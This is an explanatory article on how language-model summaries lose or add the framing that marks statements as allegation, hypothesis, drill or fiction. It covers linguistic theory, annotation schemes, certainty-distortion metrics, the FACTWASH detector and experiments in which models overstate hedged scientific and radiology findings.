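# Keeping fiction, hypotheticals and reported fact distinct when language models summarize

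## What a frame is and how a summary loses it

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue a text one piece at a time. Post-training, the stages that follow this initial learning, turns the program into an assistant that answers requests, in part by training it on answers that people or other models prefer. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as a hospital's old reports. People ask these assistants to summarize the news, put scientific findings into plain words and explain medical records. Much of what such texts contain is not presented as fact. A prosecutor alleges it, a scientist thinks it possible, a planner assumes it for an exercise, or a novelist made it up.

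The frame of a statement is the wording or setting that shows readers its status, such as fiction, hypothetical or reported fact. Frame loss occurs when a rewrite keeps the statement but drops or strengthens its frame, so that it reads as fact. A reader can then come to believe that a disaster people only rehearsed really happened. Frame addition is the opposite error, in which the rewrite adds doubt, distance or fictional status that the source did not give the statement. This can lead a reader to doubt a fault that an engineer has measured.

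### A port, an inspector and a novel

Suppose an assistant receives four texts about the same port. The first is the log of a flood drill, with the word "exercise" at the top and an entry that reads "09:40, east gate fails". The second is a report in which an inspector alleges that the gate's operator skipped two checks. The third is a warning that the lower town could flood if the port does not replace the gate. The fourth is a chapter of a novel in which the lower town floods. The assistant writes, "The east gate failed, the operator had skipped two checks, and the lower town flooded."

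Every part of that sentence has a source in the four texts. Yet the texts are also consistent with a working gate, an operator who did every check, and a dry lower town. The flood appears to have two sources, but one is a warning that makes it depend on something that may never happen, and the other is a novel. The summary also adds an order of events that is in none of the texts. "Had skipped" puts the skipped checks before the failure, and the flood comes last, so the summary reads as a case of negligence with victims.

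Drills are a difficult case because they are partly real. If the gate had really jammed during the exercise, "the east gate failed" would be true without any frame, and probably the most important line in the log. In this example the failure is scripted, but the log could describe a real failure in the same words.

### Where English puts the mark

Some frames sit inside the sentence. Reported speech and allegation need a verb such as "claims" or "alleges", or an attribution such as "according to the inspector". A hedge weakens a claim with a modal verb ("may", "could"), an adverb ("possibly") or a cautious main verb ("suggests"). *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists hedges, cautious verbs and attributions among the marks writers use to separate what is established from what is tentative. In a real case from the paper, a radiology report offered chronic obstructive pulmonary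 disease, a lung condition, as one possible explanation among others for an enlarged space behind the breastbone. A model's paraphrase attributed the enlarged space to the disease without qualification.

A condition appears in an "if" clause, often with a modal beside it, so the port's warning has two markers, and a summary can drop one while keeping the other. "The lower town could flood" keeps the hedge but drops the condition, which contained the one thing the port could do about the danger. Hypotheticals are marked by "suppose" or "imagine", or by a verb form. For example, "had the gate failed, the lower town would have flooded" normally implies that the gate held. Some languages require speakers to mark the source of a claim with a grammatical form called an evidential. English mostly uses optional words for this, and a sentence usually stays grammatical when somebody cutting for length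 removes them.

Simulation, fiction and satire often have no marker in the sentence itself. The word "exercise" may appear only once, at the top of a log, and by the fortieth line nothing distinguishes an entry from a record of real events. A novel is marked as fiction by its cover, shelf or genre. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fiction* (2019) concludes that no feature of style or syntax separates fiction from non-fiction, because any feature proposed as distinctive of one can also be found in works of the other. For example, free indirect discourse, in which a third-person narrator slips into a character's own way of thinking, was proposed as a mark of fiction. Jane Austen uses it in *Emma*, but Hemingway also used it in his early journalism. The philosopher John Searle located the difference in what the author intends to do with the words, which can't be determined from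 the words alone.

By the encyclopedia's definition, a satirical newspaper article that attacks a policy through relentless irony is non-fiction, because its author is talking about the real world, even though the sentences aren't meant literally. Regular readers of a satirical magazine know from its name to expect this before they start reading. Where a piece is published can also mislead readers. In 1980 the *Washington Post* printed Janet Cooke's "Jimmy's World" as reporting, though much of it was invented. It won a Pulitzer Prize, which she later returned.

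This makes extraction risky. A program that extracts one sentence from the inspector's report will probably keep the word "alleges", but if it extracts one line from the drill log, it leaves out the heading, and the model that receives the line can't recover the frame from the line alone.

### What follows from "claims" and from "knows"

"The inspector claims that the operator skipped two checks" contains another complete sentence, "the operator skipped two checks". The larger sentence can be true while the smaller one is false. If p is the embedded statement and F(p) is that statement inside its frame, then p does not follow from F(p) for any frame discussed so far. Frame loss is inferring p from F(p) anyway.

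Some verbs do imply that the statement embedded under them is true. If the inspector *knows* that the operator skipped two checks, then the operator skipped them. Linguists call such verbs factive. The Encyclopedia of Slavic Languages and Linguistics Online's *Factivity and Factualness* gives "know" and "regret" as examples, and "think" and "say" as examples of non-factive verbs. Factive verbs presuppose the embedded statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Presupposition* (2011) describes presupposed information as taken for granted and outside the main point of the utterance. The presupposition remains when the verb is negated. "The inspector did not know that the operator had skipped two checks" still takes the skipping for granted, while "The inspector did not claim that the operator had skipped two checks" leaves open whether it happened.

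A rewrite can lose a frame without deleting anything. Changing "the inspector claims" to "the inspector discovered" keeps the attribution, so a check for the inspector's name would still pass, but it presents the allegation as fact. The line between factive verbs, such as "discover", and non-factive verbs, such as "claim", is blurrier in practice than in textbooks. In experiments, readers more readily take a clause as true after "know" than after "discover", and after "discover" than after "reveal". Formally non-factive verbs such as "admit" and "confirm" can also leave readers believing what follows them. A change of verb may therefore shift a frame by degrees, and it isn't always obvious when a synonym becomes an error.

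Reading F(p) as a denial of p is also a mistake, because an allegation may well be correct. Similarly, Badura (2016) observes in *Truth in Fiction via Non-Standard Belief Revision* that what is true in a story is not generally true in the world, but parts of *Moby Dick* are. A summarizer that treated everything in the novel as false would reject its accurate statements about whales.

### Lewis's silent operator

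The classic account of the logic of the fictional frame is David Lewis's *Truth in fiction* (1978), which analyses some talk about stories using an operator, "in such-and-such fiction", that a speaker may state or leave implied. "Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street" is untrue as a claim about the past inhabitants of London but right as a quiz answer, where it is short for "In the Holmes stories, Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street". The operator is intensional, meaning that the truth of the whole sentence does not depend simply on whether the part inside the operator is actually true. Badura gives the example that London is a European city and that there is a bank at 221b Baker Street, which are both true in the world, although only the first is true in Doyle's stories.

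Lewis used possible worlds, complete ways that things might have been, to explain how the prefixed sentence can be true even though Holmes never lived. He considered the worlds in which somebody tells the story as known fact. On his Analysis 1, "in fiction f, p" is true if some such world where p holds differs less from the actual world than any such world where p does not hold. (If there are no worlds of that kind, the sentence is true by default.) Under this comparison, much that the author never wrote down is true in the story, such as that Holmes had a liver. Analysis 2 replaces the actual world in the comparison with the worlds that match the openly shared beliefs of the author's community.

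The choice between Analysis 1 and Analysis 2 matters for "The Speckled Band", where Holmes concludes that a snake climbed down a bell rope. Many readers identify the snake as a Russell's viper, which cannot climb ropes. Analysis 1 then implies that Holmes bungled the case, while Analysis 2 implies that he solved it, which is surely what happens in the story. A summary reporting that Holmes got it wrong would be relying on a fact about real snakes that the story excludes.

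Without the operator, the story is told as known fact, a situation Lewis could find only in other possible worlds. "In the novel, the lower town floods" is true, but "The lower town flooded" is false when it is printed among items about a real port.

Leaving the operator unstated is usually harmless, though. García-Carpintero's *Truth in Fiction Reprised* separates three uses of a sentence in connection with fiction. Austen wrote that Emma Woodhouse "had lived nearly twenty-one years in the world" as part of telling the story. A reader may repeat the sentence to report what happens in the novel, with or without a prefix. And someone may speak from outside the story and say that Emma is a fictional character. Plot summaries belong to the reporting use, and they don't need "in the novel" before each sentence because the title supplies the frame for all of them. A sentence copied from the summary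 without the title can lose that frame, so whether a rewrite has lost its frame depends partly on where people will read it.

Philosophers disagree about whether the unprefixed sentence contains a hidden operator. Some hold that it contains no hidden words and that a listener evaluates it against the world of the story instead of the actual one. The dispute matters little for summaries, because on either view the unprefixed sentence depends on its context to be true, and a rewrite can remove that context.

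Frames also nest. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, discusses a song whose singer plays Ugly Dave, a stockman who boasts of his skills until he is "duke of every blasted thing". In the song, Dave is lying, and he is duke only in the further fiction of his own boast. The summary "In this song, a stockman excels at everything" would keep the outer frame but lose the inner one and miss the joke. News has the same structure when a lawyer reports that a witness said the defendant had made a threat. Lewis admitted he could not explain how pretending to pretend differs from simply pretending, though listeners plainly hear the difference.

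Doyle's stories put Watson's war wound in his shoulder in one place and in his leg in another. In the same postscripts, Lewis came to favour counting each statement as true in the stories, but not the claim that Watson had both wounds, since he had only one. Two statements can thus hold under a single operator without their conjunction holding. The summary of the port texts joins statements from four different frames, so there is no reason to expect the result to be true anywhere, even in the novel.

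### Ways of getting a frame wrong

The port supplies an example of each error.

| Error | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Frame dropped | The inspector alleges that the operator skipped two checks. | The operator skipped two checks. |
| Frame strengthened | The lower town could flood if the port does not replace the gate. | The lower town will flood if the port does not replace the gate. |
| Frame weakened | The inspector is certain that the operator skipped two checks. | The inspector suspects that the operator skipped two checks. |
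| Frame swapped | In the drill, the east gate failed. | According to the inspector, the east gate failed. |
| Frame added | The port held a flood drill. | The port reportedly held a flood drill. |
| Frame attached to the wrong speaker | The inspector alleges that the operator skipped two checks. | The operator says that it skipped two checks. |

"Strengthened" means that the wording moves the statement closer to fact, and "weakened" means that it moves the statement further from fact. Dropping or strengthening a frame is frame loss, while adding or weakening one is frame addition. Swapping frames or naming the wrong speaker can be either. In the table's last row, an accusation has become a confession. This is arguably worse than dropping the frame, because a reader who sees an attribution has less reason to check the source.

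A summary can drop some framing words and still keep the frame. "May possibly" can be shortened to "may", and a single phrase such as "the inspector's report lists the following failings" can cover a whole paragraph of statements that don't repeat the attribution. Leaving a statement out entirely may be a bad omission, but it isn't a frame error.

Errors within an intact frame are a separate problem from losing the frame. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) uses Lewis's notion of truth in a story to define a plot hole as a statement whose negation follows from the rest of the story. The paper's best detector flagged plot holes over 50% more often in model-written summaries of stories than in the human originals. Readers of those summaries would still know that they were about stories, but would be misled about what happens in them.

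Finding a summary's words in the source doesn't settle whether the summary is accurate, either. Badura rejects the rule that a statement is true in a fiction exactly when it occurs there, partly because a sentence may occur only in an "if" clause or in a character's speech. For example, the narrator of Nabokov's *The Eye* wrongly tells readers that he is dead.

### Faithfulness, factuality and calibration

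A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true. A statement is factual if it agrees with the world. Suppose the operator did skip the two checks, as the inspector alleges but has not yet proved. The summary "The operator skipped two checks" is then factual but unfaithful. If the allegation is false, "The inspector alleges that the operator skipped two checks" is still faithful.

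Calibration concerns the model's own confidence. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% chance of being right are correct. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives the inspector's allegation a 90% chance of being true. If it then writes that the operator skipped the checks, it has still lost the frame, because it was asked to summarize the report, where the claim is an allegation.

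Belem and colleagues treat the certainty a text expresses as distinct from both factuality and calibration. They call preserving it "epistemic faithfulness" and score this by how often a rewrite changes the certainty expressed. "X may cause Y" and "X causes Y" express different certainty about the same relation, but a check that compares only who did what to whom could accept one as a paraphrase of the other.

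When a source is wrong, a summary that keeps the frame intact can often be both faithful to the source and factually accurate. "The inspector alleges that the operator skipped two checks" agrees with the report, and it is true as long as the inspector does allege it, whether or not the operator skipped them.

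## How frame loss is measured

To count lost frames, someone has to judge each statement's status in both the source and the rewrite. Linguists and computer scientists studied how to judge status in source texts long before people summarized with language models. They wanted programs that collect facts from news and medical papers to leave out rumours and guesses, so they had readers label texts by hand. The choice of labels matters because a frame without a label can't be counted as lost.

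### Labels from before language models

In *From structure to interpretation*, Saurí and Pustejovsky (2008) introduced FactBank, a collection of 208 news documents in which annotators labelled 8,837 events. Annotators gave each event a degree of certainty (certain, probable or possible) and a polarity, which records whether the event happened. In "United States may extend its naval quarantine", the extension is possible and positive. In "The size of the contingent was not disclosed", the disclosure is certain and negative. Another label covers events whose source doesn't know or doesn't commit itself. Annotators told the degrees apart by trying to add a contrary clause. "He probably died" can continue with "but it is also possible that the kidnappers kept him alive", whereas "Hotels are only thirty percent full" cannot continue with "but it is possible that they aren't".

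FactBank ties each label to a source, so one event can have several labels. In one example, the newspaper *Izvestiya* said that the G-7 leaders were pretending all was well with Russia's economy. The leaders present it as certain that all was well, *Izvestiya* presents it as certainly false, and the reporter leaves it open. In another example, Slobodan Milosevic's son says that somebody murdered his father in The Hague, and a program that doesn't record the son as the source will store the murder as fact.

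The words that set an event's frame can be several words away from the event. If the Royal Family "will continue to refuse to allow" fire inspections, the inspections won't happen, but if it "may refuse to allow" them, they might. The nearest verb is "allow" in both cases. Two annotators still reached a kappa of 0.82 on these labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In a sample of their disagreements, about two thirds came from sentences that could be read two ways, often because a phrase like "according to an investigator" could apply to all of the sentence or only part of it.

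*The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes a competition on the narrower problem of finding hedges and their scope, meaning the words that a hedge weakens. According to the organizers' page, the University of Szeged's *CoNLL-2010 Shared Task*, 23 teams took part, working on biology papers and Wikipedia articles. Scope matters for both kinds of frame error. In "The gate failed, possibly because of rust", the failure is a fact and the rust is a guess. A program that finds "possibly" but gets its scope wrong could treat the failure as doubtful too.

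The 2010 i2b2 challenge, a competition on hospital records, came closest to a list of frames. It classified each medical problem in a record as present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical or someone else's. A conditional problem arises only in certain circumstances, such as breathlessness on the stairs, while a hypothetical one is something the patient may develop later. The last class covers, for example, cancer in the patient's mother. A summary can wrongly attribute that cancer to the patient while expressing the same certainty as the note.

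PolNeAR is a corpus of 1,008 political news articles annotated for attribution. Its annotators marked the source of each reported statement, the cue that introduces it (such as "said") and the content (Kwon, 2026). Kwon's *FACTWASH* reuses the corpus to test an error detector.

| Scheme | What people labelled | Frames with no label of their own |
|---|---|---|
| FactBank | Certainty and polarity of each event, for each source | Condition, simulation, fiction |
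| CoNLL-2010 | Hedges and the words they cover | Attribution to a named source, simulation, fiction |
| i2b2 2010 | Status of each medical problem | Attribution, simulation, fiction |
| PolNeAR | Source, cue and content of reported statements | Possibility, condition, simulation, fiction |

Collections of news, encyclopedia articles, biology papers and hospital notes lack simulation and fiction, which matters when their labels are applied to other kinds of text. An annotator who applied FactBank's scheme to the entry "east gate fails" in a drill log would presumably mark the failure as certain and positive, just like a real failure.

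All four schemes also label one text at a time. To find frame loss, a program has to label both the source and the rewrite, match their statements, and compare the labels.

### Why faithfulness scores can miss a lost frame

Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, count a summary as faithful only if it follows from the source, which rules out stating an allegation as fact. A score this strict should catch the error, but in practice the error is easy to miss. The oldest automatic scores count the words that a summary shares with a reference text, and every word of "the operator skipped two checks" appears in the inspector's report, in the same order.

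Scores that measure specific kinds of error depend on which kinds their designers collected. FRANK, a benchmark that Pagnoni and colleagues published in 2021, sorts the errors in machine-written summaries into types, such as a wrong person, a wrong circumstance or information from outside the article. Kwon points out that most of its errors are hallucinations, in which the summary states something that was never in the source, so few of its labels concern frame loss. Kwon ran the FACTWASH detector on 4,800 sentences from FRANK, and it flagged 37.5% of those that all three human annotators had labeled error-free. Some of these were false alarms, but part of the disagreement is about what a summary is for. A news summary can usually leave out "according to the AP", while an assistant's notes that leave out who said something may mislead their readers.

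Koupaee and colleagues built a more elaborate judge, in which four copies of a language model debate whether a summary is faithful. Two start from the assigned position that it is, and two from the position that it isn't. They argue for up to three rounds, and if they still disagree, further copies decide. On summaries of meetings, this raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on faithful summaries and on unfaithful ones) from 68.2% for a single model to 75.1%. Without the assigned positions, the debate reached only 69.1%, so most of the gain came from making some copies look for faults.

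The debaters follow thirteen written guidelines. Two say that a summary stays consistent even when it omits crucial details. This is sensible, since a summary has to omit things, but a judge that treats "in a hypothetical scenario" as one more omitted detail will miss the error. Another guideline rejects any assumption that the document doesn't support, so a debater could cite the guidelines to argue either side.

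The same paper does name the error in its taxonomy of sixteen types of ambiguity, where the definition of decontextualization includes "presenting hypothetical scenarios as facts". In the worked example, a security expert tells a conference that if a state attacked the power grid, millions could lose electricity for weeks. She adds that this is a worst case and not a prediction. In the summary, the expert "warned that millions could be left without power for weeks" because of cyberattacks. The summary drops the "if" and her caveat but keeps the attribution and the "could", so a program that only looked for missing hedges and speakers would find nothing wrong.

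Koupaee and colleagues class such a sentence as ambiguous, meaning that a reader could reasonably defend either verdict, and they recommend removing ambiguous summaries before scoring the rest. Removing this sentence is defensible because "warned" and "could" are both nearly right. Removing a summary in which an attack had cut off millions of people would be much harder to defend. If an evaluator filtered out both, the scoring would not penalize a model that often turned scenarios into events.

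Linguists who applied the taxonomy to 770 summary sentences found 131 ambiguous ones, with 14 instances of decontextualization. Decontextualization also covers other losses of context, so fewer than 14 may be hypotheticals turned into facts. The annotators' kappa on whether a sentence was ambiguous was about 0.40 before two experts settled the disputed cases, and 0.73 afterwards. Under this taxonomy, attributing a statement to the wrong speaker is a factual error rather than an ambiguity, because a checker can look up who spoke.

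### Certainty distortion

Belem and colleagues set aside the verdict of faithful or unfaithful and measure how certain a text sounds. Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1. For a source and its rewrite, the difference is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source).

A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds more certain than the source, and a negative δ means that it sounds less certain. Certainty distortion (CD) is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. It is the sum of CD↑, the share of pairs with a positive δ, and CD↓, the share with a negative δ. For hedged claims, CD↑ corresponds to frame loss and CD↓ to frame addition.

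Suppose a model rewrites ten sentences. A judge scores one rewrite as clearly more certain than its source (+2), three as slightly more certain (+1), two as slightly less certain (−1) and four as no different (0). Then:

- CD↑ = 4/10 = 40%
- CD↓ = 2/10 = 20%
- CD = 40% + 20% = 60%

This model strengthens claims twice as often as it weakens them, but the average score is only (2 + 3 − 2)/10 = 0.3 because positive and negative scores cancel out. If three rewrites had scored +1 and three −1, the average would be zero even though the model had changed the certainty of six of the ten sentences.

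CD counts a slight shift as much as a large one. In the toy example, counting only the "clearly" verdicts would cut CD from 60% to 10%. The effect on real data is similar. When models rewrote scientific findings as news, the rates were 44.3% to 75.3% under the ordinary rule and 4.3% to 15.6% under the stricter one. A reported rate of certainty distortion therefore means little without its threshold.

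c(x) has to be estimated. One way is to train a classifier to score single sentences, as two earlier research groups had done with BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model. Belem and colleagues tested such classifiers on sentences they had edited slightly to raise or lower their certainty. The classifiers detected decreases in certainty but mostly missed increases, because their scores were already near the top. For example, one classifier gave a sentence saying that findings "suggested" the importance of the liver in a disease a 0.997 probability of being certain, and 0.999 after an edit to "strongly support". Asking a small general-purpose model for a score between 0 and 1 failed in much the same way, with a typical difference of about zero between the scores before and after an edit. A model seems to have trouble recognizing greater certainty without a second text for comparison.

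Belem and colleagues therefore estimate δ directly, without computing c(x). They give a model judge, gpt-5.4-mini, the source and the rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B", without identifying which is which. The judge describes what makes each text sound certain or uncertain, then picks one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B".

The judge compares every pair twice, with the texts swapped the second time, because their order can affect the answer. If both answers favour the same text but differ in strength, the milder one is used. If they point in opposite directions, the pair counts as a tie. Between 7% and 18% of pairs got conflicting labels, depending on the task and on the model that wrote the rewrites. The judge tended to examine the second text more thoroughly and sometimes found hedges that it had missed when the same text came first. A stronger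 model reviewed the conflicts, called half of them ties and found a real shift in about 15%. It could not resolve another third, because its own answer also changed with the order. Treating all the conflicts as ties probably makes CD slightly too low, by about two pairs in a hundred.

### How far the judge agrees with people

To validate the judge, Belem and colleagues had 129 people rate 240 pairs on the same five-point scale. Each person rated twenty pairs, so each pair received about eleven ratings. The raters were American adults with at least an undergraduate degree who had passed a screening test, but they agreed poorly. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was about 0.25.

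The judge's answers had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the consensus, which is the average rating for each pair. The average human rater's correlation with the consensus of the others was 0.34. The judge therefore predicts a group's ratings better than a typical member of the group does, which is a fair argument for using it in place of a single annotator. But a single annotator is a weak standard of comparison when annotators disagree this much, and 0.47 is far from 1. The judge's verdict on any one pair is weak evidence. A rate over hundreds of pairs is better evidence, provided that the judge's mistakes aren't mostly in the same direction.

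A preliminary test gives some idea of whether they do. It used a three-way version of the question (A, B or tie) on 100 pairs of each kind:

| Pairs of texts | Judged more certain | Judged less certain | Tie | Answer changed with order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty lowered | 0 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Certainty raised | 91 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Certainty unchanged | 9 | 4 | 62 | 25 |

The judge detects deliberate changes very well, but it also reported a shift in 13 of the 100 unchanged pairs, more often upwards than downwards. A model that preserved certainty perfectly might therefore get a CD above zero and perhaps a slight upward lean, although 13 cases are too few to be sure of the lean. Some of the 13 may be real differences, since the three researchers who checked a sample of the pairs by hand hardly agreed on the unchanged ones (a kappa of 0.22). Part of the problem is that the judge has to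 write out its reasoning, which tends to make it report a difference when two texts barely differ. Without that step it reported only 4 false shifts, but it also missed more of the real ones, finding 88 of the lowered pairs and 80 of the raised ones.

A judge might also favour text from its own model family. When Belem and colleagues rescored the rewrites with one of the older classifiers, OpenAI's small models, which are from the same family as the judge, still had some of the lowest rates in news rewriting. Favouritism is therefore an unlikely explanation for their good results.

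All of this validation concerns single sentences, but most summaries people read cover whole documents. For these, the judge must first match each claim in the source to one in the summary, and mark claims in either text that have no counterpart, so that an omission or invention isn't counted as a change in certainty. Belem and colleagues tried this on 160 edited pairs. The judge's ratings generally changed in the intended direction, but they did not compare them with human ratings.

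### Word lists, a witness and a judge

Much of Kwon's FACTWASH needs no language model. It checks the notes that an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks) stores about its conversations. For each sentence in a note, it finds the source sentence that shares the most content words, then looks for a negation, condition, hedge, attribution or date in the source that is missing from the note. If no source sentence matches, it reports the note as uncheckable instead of passing it.

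The detector recognizes these features from lists of words. Kwon tested four of the lists on 105,596 sentences annotated by other researchers, including some from PolNeAR and the CoNLL competition data. In the results below, precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, recall is the share of true cases that the detector flags, and F1 combines the two.

| Feature | Precision | Recall | F1 |
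|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Conditions | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Hedges | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Attributions | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

According to Kwon, this is because English has a small, stable set of explicit words for "not", so a list of them can be nearly complete. There is no such set for "I'm not sure" or "somebody told me". To see how much adding terms would help, Kwon wrote hedged and attributed sentences that the lists missed, then added forty terms to catch them. Recall on those sentences rose from 25% to 92%. On a new set of similar sentences, recall was 14%, and three more rounds of adding terms raised it only to 29%. The list for conditions is short, but its words have other uses. "Assuming" introduces no condition in "assuming command", and "if" means "whether" in "we tested if it held".

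A language model, which Kwon calls a witness in this role, can help with the open-ended features. It sees one sentence at a time and answers whether the sentence hedges and whether it attributes. For each yes, it must quote the words it based the answer on, and the program discards the answer if those words aren't in the sentence. On 200 test sentences for each feature, the witness raised recall from 0.62 to 0.79 on hedges and from 0.45 to 0.60 on attributions, with almost no change in precision. These gains in finding cues in single sentences did not carry over to catching bad notes. When Kwon let the witness object to real notes that the word lists had passed, it raised three objections, all wrong. In the released version, it can only withdraw an objection.

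An alternative to word lists is to show a model both the source and the note and ask whether the note would mislead a later reader. Kwon compared these model judges with the word-list detector on 44 notes from a real memory system, 20 of them bad, and on 46 adversarial notes phrased to evade the lists.

| Notes | Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Word lists | 0.73 | 0.95 |
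| Real | Judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Real | Judge, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial | Word lists | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Adversarial | Judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

When the judges objected to a real note, they were rarely wrong, but the smaller judge missed fourteen of the twenty bad notes and the larger one missed ten. They often explained passing a note by saying that it "accurately captures the core fact", so they had checked only that the claim survived. Detection was much better on the adversarial notes, where the source contained conspicuous phrases such as "rumor has it", so a judge of this kind seems to notice a missing frame only when the frame was obvious in the source.

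The comparison on real notes is biased toward the word lists, because Kwon tuned the detector's thresholds on this material and was the only person who labelled it. On notes from business email, which Kwon labelled without seeing the detector's results, its precision fell to 0.34, largely because lost frames were rare there. The judges were also given only one wording of the question. Belem and colleagues' judge, which used a narrower question and a scale, caught nearly every deliberate change in certainty. The two results are compatible, because "Which text sounds more certain?" directs a model to the frame, while a model can answer "Would this mislead anyone?" by considering only the content.

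FACTWASH also checks for errors in only one direction. It looks for frames that were in the source but are missing from the note. It doesn't detect claims that the note has weakened, and its reports list that type of change as not checked. A system that put "reportedly" in front of everything would do well on this test even though it would do badly on certainty distortion.

### What one certainty score hides

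Certainty distortion (δ) measures changes on a scale from less to more certain, and fiction and simulation have no place on that scale. If a summary repeats "the lower town flooded" from a novel without mentioning the novel, δ is zero because the certainty hasn't changed. A better judge would not necessarily help, because a sentence-by-sentence comparison leaves out the covers and headings that can identify a text as fiction or simulation. The judge would have to be given the frame along with the sentence and asked what kind of text the statement came from.

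An evaluator could instead record a statement's frame in the source and in the summary. The table below illustrates this with made-up sentences. The results in its third column are derived from the definition of δ, not measured.

| Source frame | Summary frame | Change in certainty | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility: "The east gate may have failed." | Fact: "The east gate failed." | Up | Frame loss |
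| Fact: "The east gate failed." | Possibility: "The east gate may have failed." | Down | Frame addition |
| Simulation: "East gate fails", in a drill log | Fact: "The east gate failed." | None | Frame loss |
| Fiction: "The lower town flooded", in a novel | Fact: "The lower town flooded." | None | Frame loss |
| Fact: "The east gate failed." | Simulation: "In the drill, the east gate failed." | None | Frame addition |

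## Experiments on rewriting scientific findings and radiology reports

Belem and colleagues used their certainty score to measure how often a language model changes how sure a text sounds when asked only to reword it. They began with single sentences, which leave a model little room to omit or invent content. These were scientific findings and X-ray observations, many of them hedged. The results therefore concern expressions of uncertainty, and the same models might treat an allegation, a drill or a novel quite differently.

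### Four rewriting tasks

The 397 scientific findings came from SPICED, a dataset that pairs sentences from research papers with news sentences about the same findings. The 800 medical sentences came from chest X-ray reports at a Boston hospital. Belem and colleagues chose half of these sentences for their uncertain wording, so the sample has more hedges than ordinary reports.

Five models each did four tasks. They paraphrased the scientific findings and also rewrote them as sentences for the *New York Times*. They paraphrased the X-ray sentences and also rewrote them in plain language for a patient. The table gives the certainty distortion, the percentage of rewrites that sounded more or less certain than the source.

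| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of these shifts were slight, and the measured rate depends on the judge. One of the older classifiers, run on the same rewrites, detected shifts in 29% to 42% of the news versions and in 6% to 13% of the X-ray paraphrases. It still detected more shifts in science than in medicine and more in news versions than in paraphrases, so the comparison between tasks is more reliable than any single percentage.

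The news versions show that a rewrite can become more certain than its source without adding a fact. One source sentence said that studies "provide evidence that" growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate. Claude Haiku wrote "Scientists have discovered that", and Gemini and Qwen wrote "Researchers have discovered that", which presents the regeneration as established. GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence that" and generally kept more of the researchers' phrasing, which probably explains its lower rate.

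Paraphrasing produced the same kind of error, even though it doesn't require writing for a different audience. For example, Gemini changed a claim that the happiness of having a child "may be strongest" the first time to a claim that it "is strongest" then.

Belem and colleagues suggest that the X-ray sentences came out better because models were trained on many general scientific claims, and fall back on familiar, more confident phrasings of them, but were trained on nothing about a particular patient's lungs. This is possible, although a separate test found no meaningful link between a model's own assessment of a claim and the shift in certainty.

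Differences in the prompts also explain part of the gap between the scientific and medical results. The prompt for scientific paraphrases included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source, which discourages models from keeping "suggests that" even when it is exactly right. The X-ray paraphrase prompt had no such rule. The plain-language prompt required models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations, and four of the five models did better with it than with the X-ray paraphrase prompt.

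### Which way the certainty moves

Most of the models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. On the scientific findings, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama were about evenly balanced, with strengthening-to-weakening ratios of 0.9 and 1.0. On the X-ray sentences, Llama weakened claims more often than it strengthened them, with a ratio of 0.6. Even when Belem and colleagues counted only clear shifts in the news rewrites, four of the five models strengthened claims 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as they weakened them.

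A shift towards certainty could result from the mix of sentences in the sample. A heavily hedged sentence can hardly become less certain, and a flat assertion can hardly become more certain, so a sample with many hedged sentences would produce more upward shifts even if the models had no preference. To check this, Belem and colleagues ranked the source sentences by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. If the mix of sentences fully explained the shift, models would weaken the most certain findings about as often as they strengthened the least certain ones. Instead, four of the five models strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain findings, while the models weakened only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. On the X-ray sentences, the corresponding figures were 25% to 30% and under 16%. Llama was the exception in both sets, weakening confident sentences at least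 as often as it strengthened hedged ones.

Claude Haiku and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the findings that were already among the most confidently stated. For example, where a source said "We show" that a single meal had a lasting impact, Gemini wrote that the analysis "proves" it.

Weakening is common too, and it is easier to overlook because it looks like caution. In one source, researchers claimed "remarkable efficacy" for a drug delivery system tested on tumours in chicken eggs. Claude Haiku wrote in its news version that the system "shows promise". A science editor might well prefer that wording, but it is weaker than the researchers' claim.

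### Rewriting a rewrite

Texts are often reworded by several people in turn. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase a sentence, then repeatedly paraphrase its own latest version, for five rounds in total. They compared every version with the original.

For the scientific findings, nearly all the distortion appeared in the first round, and the rates then levelled off. For the X-ray sentences, the share of versions that sounded more certain than the original kept growing. It rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five for Claude Haiku, and by 13 to 20 percentage points across the models. The share that sounded less certain hardly changed, and it stayed under 15% for every model except Llama.

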